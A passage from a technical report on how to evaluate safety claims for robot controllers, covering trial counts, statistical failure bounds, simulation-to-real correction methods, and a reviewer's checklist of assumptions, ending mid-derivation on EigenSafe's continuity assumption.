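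Experimenters have to count every run after the official start, including those in which a person intervened. If an operator presses the stop button in one of 20 runs and the experimenters leave that run out, they report 19 runs without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 15% on the failure rate. Counting the run as a failure raises the bound to 22%. The operator may have been too cautious, so the experimenters could report both figures. Developers of self-driving cars sometimes estimate what the car would have done without the intervention, but that estimate depends on a model of the car and the traffic.

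### How researchers report trials

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, write that studies of robot manipulation often use only 10 to 60 hardware trials. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands, of which 89 included a real robot. Of those 89, 19 did not give the number of trials. Among the 39 papers that gave a number per task or condition, the most common was 10 and the median was 15. The survey relied on notes made with help from a language model, so it may have missed some numbers that the papers state.

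There appears to be no comparable count for papers on safe control, and individual papers differ widely. Majumdar and colleagues reported 20 flights of their drone, while Mestres and colleagues did not report the number of trials for either of their physical robots.

Samples of this size are too small even for the comparisons that most of these papers make. According to Abuelsamen, 20 runs per method are not enough to distinguish two methods whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points (for example, 14 successes versus 10). Distinguishing them reliably would take 57 matched pairs of runs. The survey cites a warning from a team at the Toyota Research Institute that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

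Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that authors report:

- the exact definition of success, which somebody other than the evaluator should write before the first run
- the number of runs under each condition, rather than percentages alone
- the starting conditions, and how they relate to those in the training data
- whether the policies ran in the same session, in mixed order, without the evaluator knowing which one was running
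- a statistical analysis, such as an interval for the success rate
- the common and surprising ways in which the robot failed, with descriptions and images.

The first recommendation matters because observers can disagree about whether a run succeeded. Three co-authors once watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it back on the table. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success. "Collision" and "unsafe contact" are at least as open to interpretation, and an evaluator who decides what they mean after watching the video can easily excuse a borderline case.

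### Comparing policies with fewer runs

Snyder and colleagues try to get more information from each run. Their method compares an old and a new policy by a graded score, such as the fraction of subtasks completed, and lets the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It keeps a running total $X$ that starts at 1. After each pair of runs, one with each policy, the evaluator updates it:

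$$X_{\text{new}} = \big(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big)\,X$$

The scores $r$ and the weight $\xi$ lie between 0 and 1, and the method sets $\xi$ before the pair's scores are known. The evaluator declares the new policy better once $X$ reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check after every pair without raising the risk of a false positive above that level.

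The paper tests the method on recorded hardware runs for five tasks. A fixed plan of 50 runs per policy and task, a number the paper calls arbitrary, takes 500 runs in total. The new method needed 286 runs with graded scores, while the best sequential method using only success or failure needed 376. An older sequential method needed only 260 with graded scores, so most of the saving on these tasks seems to come from the scores rather than the new test. The 70% saving in the paper's abstract comes from simulated runs. The guarantee assumes independent runs under unchanged conditions, so reorganising the laboratory would undermine this method too.

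### Failures too rare to appear

These savings help a research group choose between two policies, but they don't help much with rare harmful failures. Suppose one policy injures someone in 1 run out of 1,000 and another in 1 out of 10,000. If each policy runs 20 times, there is about a 98% chance that neither injures anyone. In that case, no statistical method can determine from the injury counts which policy is more dangerous. Graded scores reduce the number of runs needed because partial progress varies from run to run, but there is no such variation in injuries when none occur.

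Showing with 95% confidence that the injury rate is below 1 in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without an injury. Abuelsamen cites an automated test station that completed about 850 runs of a robot arm in 24 hours. At that pace, 30,000 runs would take about five weeks of continuous testing. If the developers then change the policy, they can't assume the old runs apply to the new version.

Success rates can also leave out harm. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give an example report in which a robot succeeds if it puts an energy bar on a tray, and they state that collisions with other objects do not count as failures. They recorded collisions separately in a test of three policies that flip and serve a pancake. The least successful policy served the pancake in 4 of 23 runs but never collided with anything, while a policy with 11 successes in 17 runs collided twice. These results do not establish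 which policy is safer, because 23 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of 12%, about the rate observed for the other policy (2 in 17).

One way to study a rare harmful event is to divide it into steps that happen more often. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) describes a camera system that predicts where a person's joints will be. The researchers count how often a joint leaves the predicted region. They then replay the failed predictions at random positions around the robot and count how often the robot would have touched the person dangerously. If predictions fail at most 1% of the time and at most 2% of those failures lead to dangerous contact, the combined rate is at most 1 in 5,000. But the second percentage depends on whether the random positions resemble those of people in the real workplace. The researchers also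 acknowledge that the system has no redundant hardware, so it could not meet a fault-tolerant safety category on its own, however low the estimated rate.

A proof can reduce the number of runs in a similar way. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that sampling alone would need about three billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails less than once in a billion runs. If a proof covers everything except a region $R$ that comes up with probability $w$, then

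$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = w \cdot \Pr(\text{failure} \mid R)$$

If $R$ comes up in 1% of runs, 300 successful runs inside $R$ are enough to put the overall failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Direct testing would need 100 times as many runs. On a robot, however, this works only if the proof's assumptions are true everywhere outside $R$, which someone has to check.

### Violations and false assumptions

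Physical trials are good at showing that a claim is false. If a paper claims that the robot never leaves its safe set, one violation refutes it. Twenty random runs have an 88% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in one run out of ten, but only an 18% chance if it occurs in one out of a hundred. Mistakes in wiring, units or the sign of a command tend to show up in nearly every run, so even five runs can catch them.

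A few runs can also test the assumptions in a proof, which is usually much more informative than counting failures. A 20-second run at 50 control cycles a second provides 1,000 measurements of the computer's delay, which vary even if nothing goes wrong. This is how Lunardi and colleagues found that 92% of control cycles stayed within the planned 10 milliseconds. Experimenters can also record how quickly the brakes respond, how closely an arm follows its commands, and how much the robot's position estimate differs from an external tracking system's. They should report the largest error as well as the average, because a proof usually depends on the largest.

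*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) connects such measurements to a theorem about a planner for a rover. In test runs of the complete system, 40 of 5,537 sensed values (0.72%) disagreed with the true state in the simulator. Separate random trials varied this error rate to test how much error the theorem's conclusion could tolerate, and produced no hazardous actions at 0.72%. This is more useful than reporting only that the assumption was false, because it shows whether a violation of that size matters. However, 0.72% is an average, and the error rate ranged from 0.57% for reading serial plates to 4.69% for recognising what the rover was holding.

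### A worked example: logging the model error

Take the wheeled robot with a barrier filter whose boundary the designer moved inwards by 10 cm to allow for model error. With $\gamma = 2$ per second, that margin is enough only if the barrier value $h$, here a distance in metres, never falls more than 0.2 m/s faster than the model predicts. To test this assumption, the experimenters divide each run into windows of 0.1 s and calculate a residual for each:

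$$r_k = \frac{\hat h_{k+1} - h_{k+1}}{0.1\ \text{s}}$$

Here $\hat h_{k+1}$ is the model's prediction for the end of the window, based on the measured state and the command at the start of the window. The tracking system measures the actual value, $h_{k+1}$. A positive residual means that the robot lost more distance than the model predicted.

1. Write down the assumed limit of 0.2 m/s and fix the number of runs at 59.
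2. For each run, draw the starting position, speed, battery charge and type of floor at random from the stated test distribution.
3. Run the robot for 20 seconds and keep the largest of the 200 residuals.
4. Take the largest value over all 59 runs, add the possible measurement error, and compare the sum with 0.2 m/s.

Suppose the largest residual is 0.16 m/s and the measurement error is at most 0.02 m/s. The sum is 0.18 m/s, so the assumption held in every window.

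Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, proved what such a result says about later samples. They drew pairs of states and commands at random and measured the difference between model and robot for each. The largest of $N$ differences is an upper limit for a new one with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and this statement has confidence

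$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

The same argument works if each sample is the largest residual from a whole run. With $N = 59$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the experimenters can be 95% confident that the error will stay within 0.18 m/s throughout at least 95% of further runs from the same distribution. They can't use all 11,800 windows as the sample size, because windows from one run share the same floor and battery.

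The result does not prove the assumption, because the theorem needs the limit to hold at all times and up to 5% of runs may still exceed it. If everything else in the proof is correct, the experiment supports only the claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of runs are safe. Each window also averages the error over 0.1 s, so a shorter peak could go unnoticed.

The log contains only states that the robot visited. If the policy rarely approaches the edge of the safe set, the experiment provides few measurements of hard braking, which the proof relies on most. The gap between simulator and robot can also change with the surroundings, as *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) found. The residuals also don't test other assumptions, such as whether the robot detects every obstacle or whether its brakes have enough force left to bring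 it back after an error.

The log would have been just as useful if the assumption had failed. If the largest residual plus measurement error had come to 0.26 m/s, the designer could not have relied on the assumed limit, even if the robot had never come close to a wall. The designer could then have calculated a new safety margin of 13 cm (0.26 divided by 2) without waiting for a collision.

A robot can keep checking its learned model against new measurements after the experiment ends. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes a method for doing this during operation. In the paper's example, the method detects a disagreement and keeps the vehicle out of the region where the model is unreliable.

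### Near misses and hard cases

If the limit is 10 cm, 20 runs in which a robot never comes within 30 cm of a person are more reassuring than 20 in which it once passes at 10.2 cm, though both count as 20 runs without a violation. Authors should therefore report the smallest margin in each run. The calculation for residuals also applies to margins. After 20 independent runs, one can be 95% confident that at least 86% of further runs will have a margin no smaller than the smallest observed. Predicting how often a run will fall below that value requires an assumption about the distribution's shape that 20 runs can hardly test.

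Kress-Gazit and colleagues calculate margins from a formal statement of the rule. A margin is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it violates it. One rule required a robot's hand to stay above a certain height whenever it touched a bowl. Runs with contact had margins near zero, in units of height, while runs without contact had margins around 80, in units of the contact sensor. An average over all runs would have been meaningless, so authors need to give the units and show the individual values.

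Random runs are an inefficient way to find mistakes because they spend much of their time on easy situations. *ROBOGATE* (2026) uses simulation to look for the boundary between success and failure, then concentrates its tests there. For a simulated arm, success fell to 50% at a friction coefficient of about 0.49, with a fairly narrow confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.55. The threshold for the object's mass was much less certain, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.75 kg. An experimenter with time for ten physical runs could use these results to choose slippery objects first.

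Theory can suggest hard cases too. The high-order barrier filter with $\gamma = 2$ stopped the robot in front of the wall in every run that began far away. A single run that begins 3 m from the wall at 5 m/s would show that the filter can require braking at 8 m/s² when the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s². Full braking would still stop the robot half a metre from the wall, so the experiment is reasonably safe. To detect the problem, the experimenters would have to log whether the filter found an allowed command, not just whether the robot hit the wall.

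Experimenters who want a failure rate as well should report the hard cases separately and leave them out of the count of random runs.

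## How far simulation can stand in for physical trials

Simulation can provide far more runs than physical robots can. Mestres and colleagues trained with thousands of simulated robots at once, while many hardware studies report ten or twenty runs. How far simulated runs can replace physical ones depends on their purpose. A fairly crude simulator can help find failures. A simulator used to rank two controllers has to put them in the same order as physical trials would, and one used to estimate how often a robot will fail also has to match the physical failure rate.

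### Finding failures

A simulator used to find failures only has to identify situations worth testing on the robot. If the robot then fails in one of them, the failure is real, even if the simulator is poor. A false alarm wastes some time on the test track. A missed failure is more serious, because nobody will think to test a situation that looked safe in simulation.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations of a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. The researchers ran 1,294 versions, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked and how long they paused. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart, and about 2% of the versions broke this rule.

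The team then tested seven versions on a track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. Two had failed in simulation, and in eight runs of those two, the real car broke the rule five times and hit the dummy once. The other five had been safe in simulation. In 15 runs of those, the car broke the rule once, passing 1.94 metres from the dummy when the simulator had predicted 5.85. Setting up the equipment alone took eight people half a day, so it helped to know which versions to try first.

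Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested a small rover whose neural network steers it using camera images. Their program searches for small patches of image noise that push the steering far off course. They tried a selection of these patches on the physical rover. Of the patches that made the simulated rover fail, 95% also made the physical one fail. But only 67% of the physical failures also occurred in simulation, and 28 patches that were harmless in simulation made the physical rover fail. These percentages describe only the patches they selected.

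Some simulated failures are too dangerous to reproduce in physical trials. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, suggest searching recordings of real traffic for scenes that match the simulated one, then checking whether the failure also occurs with the real sensor data. If it doesn't, the artificial images may have caused the simulated failure.

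### When the simulator runs the theorem's own model

Many papers with a safety theorem use simulation to illustrate it, and these experiments are easy to misread. For the robot that drives towards a wall at 5 m/s with a barrier filter, the theorem assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s², and the simulated brakes deliver exactly that. If the theorem is correct and the program follows it, the simulated robot cannot hit the wall, so ten thousand safe runs provide no more evidence about the real brakes than one run would.

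If the simulator runs the same model that the theorem assumes, validating the safety guarantee in it is circular, because the experiment tests the code but not the assumption. Testing the code is still useful, since it can reveal a wrong sign, an optimisation problem with no solution, or a function that was never a valid barrier. But the paper should describe the experiment as a test of the code.

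A simulation can test how much a theorem's assumption matters only if it includes something the theorem leaves out. Rohrs and colleagues did this by adding fast dynamics that the adaptive control proofs had left out. Suppose a robot's filter starts to brake 3 metres from a wall, half a metre earlier than the model requires. Researchers can lower the simulated deceleration step by step until the robot no longer stops in time, at about 4.2 m/s². The simulation gives the minimum deceleration the robot needs, but researchers still have to measure whether the real brakes can achieve it.

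Testing a learned policy can be circular in the same way, even when there is no theorem. If researchers train and test the policy in the same simulator, it may learn to exploit errors in the simulated physics, and the test will contain the same errors. This setup is common for robot hands. Abuelsamen found that 54 of 113 methods train by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator, and writes that researchers now use the simulator in place of analysis and a score in place of proof.

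Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, complained in the open letter *Robot simulators and why I will probably reject your paper* (Robohub, 2014) that he had been reviewing simulation papers in which researchers proposed an algorithm, tested it in a simulator and declared that it worked. He wanted authors to name the simulator and its version, describe how it models the robot, release the code, and explain how they had validated any simulator they built themselves. He also demanded that they analyse how the limits of the simulator, the simulated environment and the robot model were likely to have affected the results, and take this into account in their conclusions. He admitted that one of his own most cited papers had not met this standard.

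Winfield's demand still applies at venues that accept papers based on simulation alone. For a safety claim, the analysis is most useful if it includes the direction in which each limit biases the result, because a general remark that simulators are imperfect doesn't help readers interpret that result. For example, if the simulated floor is never slippery, stopping distances will be too short and the collision rate is probably too low.

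Physical failures can help locate these limits. The survey *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that stalls while opening a drawer. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, where the robot approaches the drawer in the same way but opens it easily. The error is therefore most likely in the simulated drawer, not in the robot's perception or grasp. *Physical AI* also warns that researchers may call a transfer from simulation "zero-shot" even if they used real data to set the simulator's parameters or choose the final policy.

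### Ranking controllers

A developer who only wants to pick the better of two policies can tolerate inaccurate simulated success rates as long as the better policy still scores higher. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments, for this purpose. They adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed recorded movements, and placed photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects. They did not aim to reproduce a policy's behaviour exactly or to replace physical evaluation altogether.

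They measured agreement between simulated and real success rates with the Pearson correlation and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). The Pearson correlation is 1 if the simulated and real rates lie on a rising straight line, and near 0 if they have no linear relation. The MMRV measures only errors in how the simulator ranks the policies. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all policies. If two policies succeed in 70% and 60% of real runs and the simulator reverses them, the MMRV is 0.10.

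For six policies on one type of robot, the average correlation was 0.924 and the average MMRV was 0.056. This was strong evidence for using SIMPLER to compare those policies on those tasks, which involved mostly rigid objects. Simulated success rates could still depend on small details. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colouring but succeeded in 29.3% of runs with an adjusted version. The researchers then covered the real arm in gift wrap and confirmed that Octo-Base was more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another policy was.

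Later tests were less favourable. *AutoEval* (2025) found that SIMPLER sometimes matched physical results well but was unreliable. For example, a policy called Open-π0 usually succeeded at putting an eggplant in a sink on the physical robot but performed very poorly at the same task in simulation.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 physical runs of five newer policies. The average correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. The physical ranking is uncertain because each combination of policy, task and type of change to the scene was run only five times. Still, SIMPLER's 2024 result can't be assumed to hold for other policies and tasks. The policies' weaknesses in REALM were also the most similar to those on the robot. For example, unfamiliar objects caused the most trouble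 in both.

A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still get their success rates very wrong. In *SimFoundry* (2026), the simulator put three policies in the right order on each of two tasks. But one policy stacked dishes in every physical run and only 34% of simulated runs, and it stored a marker in 48% of physical runs and 4% of simulated ones. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, found errors in the opposite direction. A simulated copy of a low-cost arm ranked five policies exactly as the real arm did, but overestimated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. Evidently, readers can't apply a standard correction to a simulated rate.

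These studies ranked policies by task success, but a ranking by safety may differ, as the pancake test of Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggested. Using a simulator to choose the safer controller requires paired evidence from simulation and physical trials about collisions or any other relevant harm.

There is also no general test for whether a simulator is good enough. The organisers of *How Real Is Real Enough?* (2026), a CoRL workshop planned for November 2026, write that the field lacks such a test for scenes reconstructed from everyday images and video, and that what counts as good enough depends on the policy and the task.

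### SureSim: correcting the simulator with paired runs

Researchers can measure the error in a simulated success rate and subtract it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called SureSim to do this.

1. Draw $n+N$ situations at random from the test distribution.
2. Run the policy in simulation in all of them, and call the scores $f_i$. A score lies between 0 for failure and 1 for success.
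3. Pick $n$ of the situations at random and run the policy there on the robot too. Call these scores $Y_i$.
4. Estimate the average real score as

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i$$

The second term is the simulated average, and the first corrects its bias. If the policy succeeds in 85% of simulated runs, but its success rate in the paired runs is 10 percentage points lower on the robot than in simulation, the estimate is 75%. On average over repeated experiments, the estimate equals the true value, however inaccurate the simulator is. The confidence interval around it is valid for any number of trials, because its proof assumes only random sampling and scores with a fixed range.

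Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and took about 2,100 more from a digital library. One policy had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and they tested whether it could do the same with other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose model they had fine-tuned to put seven objects in a box. They gave partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp.

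The table shows results for 60 paired trials, averaged over 100 random selections from the physical data. The intervals have 90% confidence. The saving is relative to the number of physical trials that would give an equally narrow interval without simulation.

| Experiment | Extra simulated trials | Correlation between paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Physical trials saved |
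|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 700 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 2,100 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | 2,100 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, the interval's width fell from 0.187 to 0.16. Each of the 60 trials was an average over five starting positions, so the arm made 300 attempts. The reduction is useful, but an interval 16 percentage points wide is still far too wide to establish a low failure rate. Adding simulations also soon stopped helping. In a check with up to 50,000 extra simulations for π0, the interval had nearly reached its minimum width by 5,000, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 physical trials.

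In the last row, the gap was too large for simulation to help. The researchers had left out the hardest starting position, and π0 then did very well, averaging 0.983 on the real robot. Its few imperfect results there were unrelated to those in simulation, so subtracting the simulated scores only added noise. This is worrying for safety, because a robot nearly ready for use should also fail rarely.

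The method requires the extra simulated situations to come from the same distribution as the physical ones. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so Badithela and colleagues had to use the library instead, after removing objects unlike the physical ones. In the second experiment, π0's average simulated score was 0.820 on models of the physical objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The library objects may have been harder, in which case the formula would give about 0.78 for a policy that averaged 0.825 on the real objects, and the paired runs would not correct this difference.

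### How closely paired outcomes must agree

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of runs both on the robot and in simulation, with each success counted as 1 and each failure as 0. The variance of a real outcome is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With unlimited simulations, the uncertainty in SureSim's estimate comes only from the difference $Y - f$, which is 0 when the paired outcomes agree and 1 or −1 when they don't. This difference averages zero, so its variance is the share of pairs that disagree. The correction therefore reduces uncertainty only if fewer than 16% of pairs disagree.

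If 90% of the pairs agree, the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.10, and 63 paired trials are as informative as 100 physical trials alone. If only 80% agree, the variance rises to 0.20, and it takes 125 paired trials to match 100 physical ones. The simulator in the second case has exactly the right success rate and agrees with the robot more often than the 68% expected by chance, but using it still makes the estimate less precise. Pairing reduces the variance only when agreement exceeds 84%. In Hickok's experiments, agreement ranged from 56% to 91%.

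A related method avoids this loss by giving less weight to a poor simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated scores by a coefficient that depends on their correlation $\rho$ with the real ones. With the best coefficient and unlimited simulations, the variance is

$$(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

which is never larger than the variance of the real scores. In the example with 80% agreement, $\rho$ is 0.375 and the variance is about 0.14 instead of 0.20. But the researchers have to estimate the coefficient and the variance from the paired trials. Badithela and colleagues object that the resulting interval has no guarantee for small samples. In a test where one simulator played the part of the real world, the interval contained the true value less often as they added simulations.

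### Failures that the simulator misses

Both methods estimate an average. Luo and colleagues point out that validating a robot also requires considering rare extreme results and known failure modes, which their method does not address. The following argument about rare failures is this report's own.

Let $m$ be the probability that a run fails on the robot although the same run succeeds in simulation. Every real failure either has a matching simulated failure or is one of these missed failures, so

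$$\Pr(\text{real failure}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{simulated failure}) + m$$

More simulations can make the estimate of the first term on the right arbitrarily precise, but they provide no information about $m$, which depends on what happens on the robot. If $n$ random paired trials contain no missed failure, the 95% upper bound on $m$ is about $3/n$, as it is for any event that never occurs in $n$ independent trials.

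Suppose a team runs 60 paired physical and simulated trials and a million extra simulations, all without a failure. The simulated failure rate is then below about 3 in a million. But the upper bound on the rate of real failures that the simulator misses is still about 5%, so the bound on all real failures is no better than the 60 physical trials alone would give.

A better formula cannot remove this limit. Suppose one of two robots slips on wet floors and fails in 4% of its runs. A simulator without wet floors would produce identical results for both robots. The slipping robot would also complete all 60 physical trials without a failure about 9% of the time. A method that used only these data to declare the failure rate below 4% would therefore be wrong more often than the 5% that a claim with 95% confidence allows.

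Choosing physical trials where the simulated robot failed doesn't help to bound $m$ either, since missed failures occur where the simulated run succeeded. A pessimistic simulator doesn't rule out missed failures. The simulated robot can fail far more often overall than the real one, as in *SimFoundry*, even if the simulator leaves out a critical hazard.

Missed failures are common enough to take seriously. They include the 28 patches that were harmless to the simulated rover but not to the physical one. In Hickok's paired runs, the simulated arm succeeded where the real arm failed in 57 cases, and the reverse happened in 10. These were task failures rather than injuries, but they show that a simulator can miss many more failures than it falsely predicts.

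### What physical knowledge can add

An engineer could fairly object that this argument treats the simulator as a black box. Engineers know from physics, without a crash test, that a heavier robot takes longer to stop with the same braking force. Such knowledge can justify claiming a much lower failure rate than a few trials can, especially when a failure requires several faults at once.

Suppose the wheeled robot hits the wall only if its brakes are weak and its camera detects the wall late. The engineers test the brakes 3,000 times and the camera 3,000 times under the conditions of use, and find neither fault. Each fault then has a probability below about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If the faults are independent, a collision has a probability below 1 in a million. Showing this by direct testing would take about three million runs without a collision.

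The calculation relies on a fault model, which describes what can go wrong and how often. To use it in a safety claim, the authors would need:

- a reason to believe that the list of faults is complete, because a wet floor that nobody listed is again a missed failure
- a measured rate for each fault, from real parts in realistic conditions
- evidence about whether the faults occur together
- physical tests with the faults deliberately introduced, to confirm that the simulator is right about what happens then.

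The third item can greatly change the result. If cold mornings both weaken the brakes and fog the camera, detection might also be late in one in ten cases of weak brakes, which would raise the bound from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. For the last item, the engineers could deliberately reduce the braking force in a physical test with a foam wall and compare the stopping distance with the simulated one.

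A more general approach is to bound how far the robot's real path can differ from the simulated one. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* explains that such a bound would let a safety guarantee transfer from simulation to the real car. The researchers measured the worst deviation in position or timing for four track runs, and the averages were about 5 to 11, in metres or seconds. Their safety rule concerned a distance of 2.5 metres, so they concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support a guarantee.

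As with the logged model error, even a small measured deviation would not prove a bound for every run. A proof would require a physical reason why the deviation cannot grow larger, such as a guaranteed minimum friction between the tyres and the floor.

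## What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer can settle many arguments about a safety paper by finding the sentence that makes the safety claim and checking whether the paper has the evidence that claim needs. The table covers five common claims, and its last column gives the strongest wording that the listed evidence supports.

| Claim | Assumptions to check | Least evidence that supports it | Wording it permits |
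|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance proved for a model | An allowed input exists at every state in the set, within the real motor limits; the conditions of every theorem the proof borrows | A complete proof, but no robot | "If A holds, the modelled robot never leaves the set." |
| Invariance claimed for the robot | All of the above, plus model error, delays, sensing, and a match between program and theorem | The proof, a physical reason for each bound, and measurements on the robot that agree with it | "The robot stays in the set under these conditions, which we checked as follows." |
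| Failure probability below $p$ on a stated distribution | Independent random runs, a frozen controller, and a run length, failure definition and stopping rule chosen in advance | About $3/p$ runs without a failure for 95% confidence, and more if any run fails | "With 95% confidence, fewer than a fraction $p$ of such runs fail." |
| Fewer violations than a baseline | The same tasks, starting states and definition of a violation; similar effort in tuning both methods | Enough runs to make a chance result unlikely | "Fewer violations than method B on these tasks." |
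| No collision observed | The authors counted every run and defined a collision beforehand | The number, length and conditions of the runs | "No collision in $n$ runs under these conditions." |

An invariance claim about the robot needs the most evidence, because if even one assumption is unsupported, it is only a claim about the model. In that case, the authors can still report what they observed on the robot, but as a separate result. A failure probability may refer to a simulator, provided the authors say so.

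Comparisons with a baseline often look more convincing than they are. Suppose the baseline collides in 6 of 20 runs and the new method in 1 of 20. If the two methods were equally safe, a gap at least this large in either direction would still arise by chance about 9% of the time. Even a convincing comparison shows only that one method is safer than another. Kim calls methods "safety-informed" if they encourage safe behaviour through penalties or rewards but don't rule out unsafe actions. An author who has only a comparison could use this term.

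For invariance claims, Kim recommends stating which set is invariant, the region of states where the claim applies, and whether the claim covers continuous time or only the instants when the controller acts. If an abstract leaves these out, the reviewer can ask for one sentence that supplies them.

### Making an inventory of assumptions

Most of the second column concerns assumptions. Papers tend to put some of them under a heading and others in a definition, a footnote or the value of a constant. A reviewer can collect them in four steps.

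1. Write down every assumption in the theorem and the definitions it uses. Add those the program makes, for example that the solver finishes within each control cycle.
2. Find the line of the proof that fails without the assumption.
3. Give it a status. It is *verified* if someone has proved it or checked every case, *measured* if there are data from the robot, *plausible* if there is a physical reason but no number, or *known to be false*.
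4. Work out what happens to the robot if the assumption fails.

The second step often shortens the list. If no line of the proof depends on an assumption, either the authors can drop the assumption or the proof is missing a step. The second step also shows how exactly each assumption must hold. If a proof uses a braking limit only to calculate a stopping distance, a slightly larger margin can cover a small error in the limit. There may be no such margin when the proof needs a valid bound on a function's norm, or calibration runs that are exchangeable with later ones.

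An assumption known to be false can still do little harm. Robohub's *robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications* describes a method that keeps a robot arm within its constraints while it learns. The researchers say that violations cannot be zero, because the controller works in discrete steps, but can be made arbitrarily small. They consider this acceptable on real robots, whose measurements and motors are imperfect anyway. They have named the false assumption and its consequence, though a reviewer might still ask how large the violations were on the arm.

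A reviewer should not accept "standard" as the status of an assumption. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* and published its reviews (NeurIPS, 2019). One reviewer praised the paper's strong guarantees, remarked that the assumptions "appear to be standard", and moved on to the comparison with earlier work. An assumption is standard if other researchers have made it too, which is little evidence that it is true of a robot. Knowledge of the relative degree was also a standard assumption in adaptive control before Rohrs and colleagues examined it.

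### EigenSafe's "mild and standard" assumptions

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, defend their assumptions one by one in an appendix, which makes it possible to test the defence. They study robots whose motion is partly random. For a fixed policy, let $Z(t,x)$ be the probability that a robot starting in state $x$ has not failed after $t$ steps. They prove that in the long run

$$Z(t,x) \approx c\,\varphi(x)\,\gamma^t$$

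$\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and describes the whole policy. If it is 0.999, each additional 1,000 steps reduces the probability of no safety violations to about 37% of its previous value. The function $\varphi$ measures how safe one starting state is relative to another, and $c$ is a constant. A neural network learns a version of $\varphi$ that also depends on the action, so the robot can score possible actions by safety.

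If the robot moves on a small grid, $\gamma$ and $\varphi$ are the largest eigenvalue of an ordinary matrix and its eigenvector, and a computer can find them directly. A real robot has infinitely many states. The assumptions make this case behave like the matrix:

- The set $C$ of allowable states is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- The probability density of the next state, $p(y\,|\,x)$, is continuous in both the current state $x$ and the next state $y$.
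- From any allowable state, the robot has some chance of getting close to any other before it fails, within a fixed number of steps.

Jang and colleagues call these conditions "mild and standard" for real robots.

They justify compactness by pointing out that joints have mechanical limits, motors saturate, and workspaces are finite. But the sets in their own simulations are not compact as written. For a running robot with 17 state variables, $C$ contains every state in which the torso is below a certain height. For a hopping robot with 11 variables, the torso must stay above a certain height, and for a four-legged robot that carries a ball, the ball must stay above a certain height. Each definition restricts one number and leaves the others free, including all the speeds. Joint limits do not bound speeds, and torque limits bound acceleration rather than speed.

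In the inventory, compactness is plausible and easy to fix, and a reviewer should ask for a sentence about it. Friction and the simulator's limits probably keep the speeds finite, so the authors could add generous bounds to the definition of $C$. They would then have to either show that the robot never exceeds those bounds or count it as a failure when it does. With generous bounds, the second option would hardly change the safety probability.

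Continuity is more doubtful, because contact makes motion jump. Suppose a ball is falling towards a plate. If it lands just before the end of a time step, it is moving up at 0.5 m/s when the step ends. If it started a hair's breadth higher, it has not landed yet and is still moving down at 1 m/s. Jang and colleagues argue that noise smooths such jumps. Let $F(x)$ be the next state without noise and $q$ the density of the noise. Then

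$$p(y\,|\,x) = q\big(y - F(x)\big)$$

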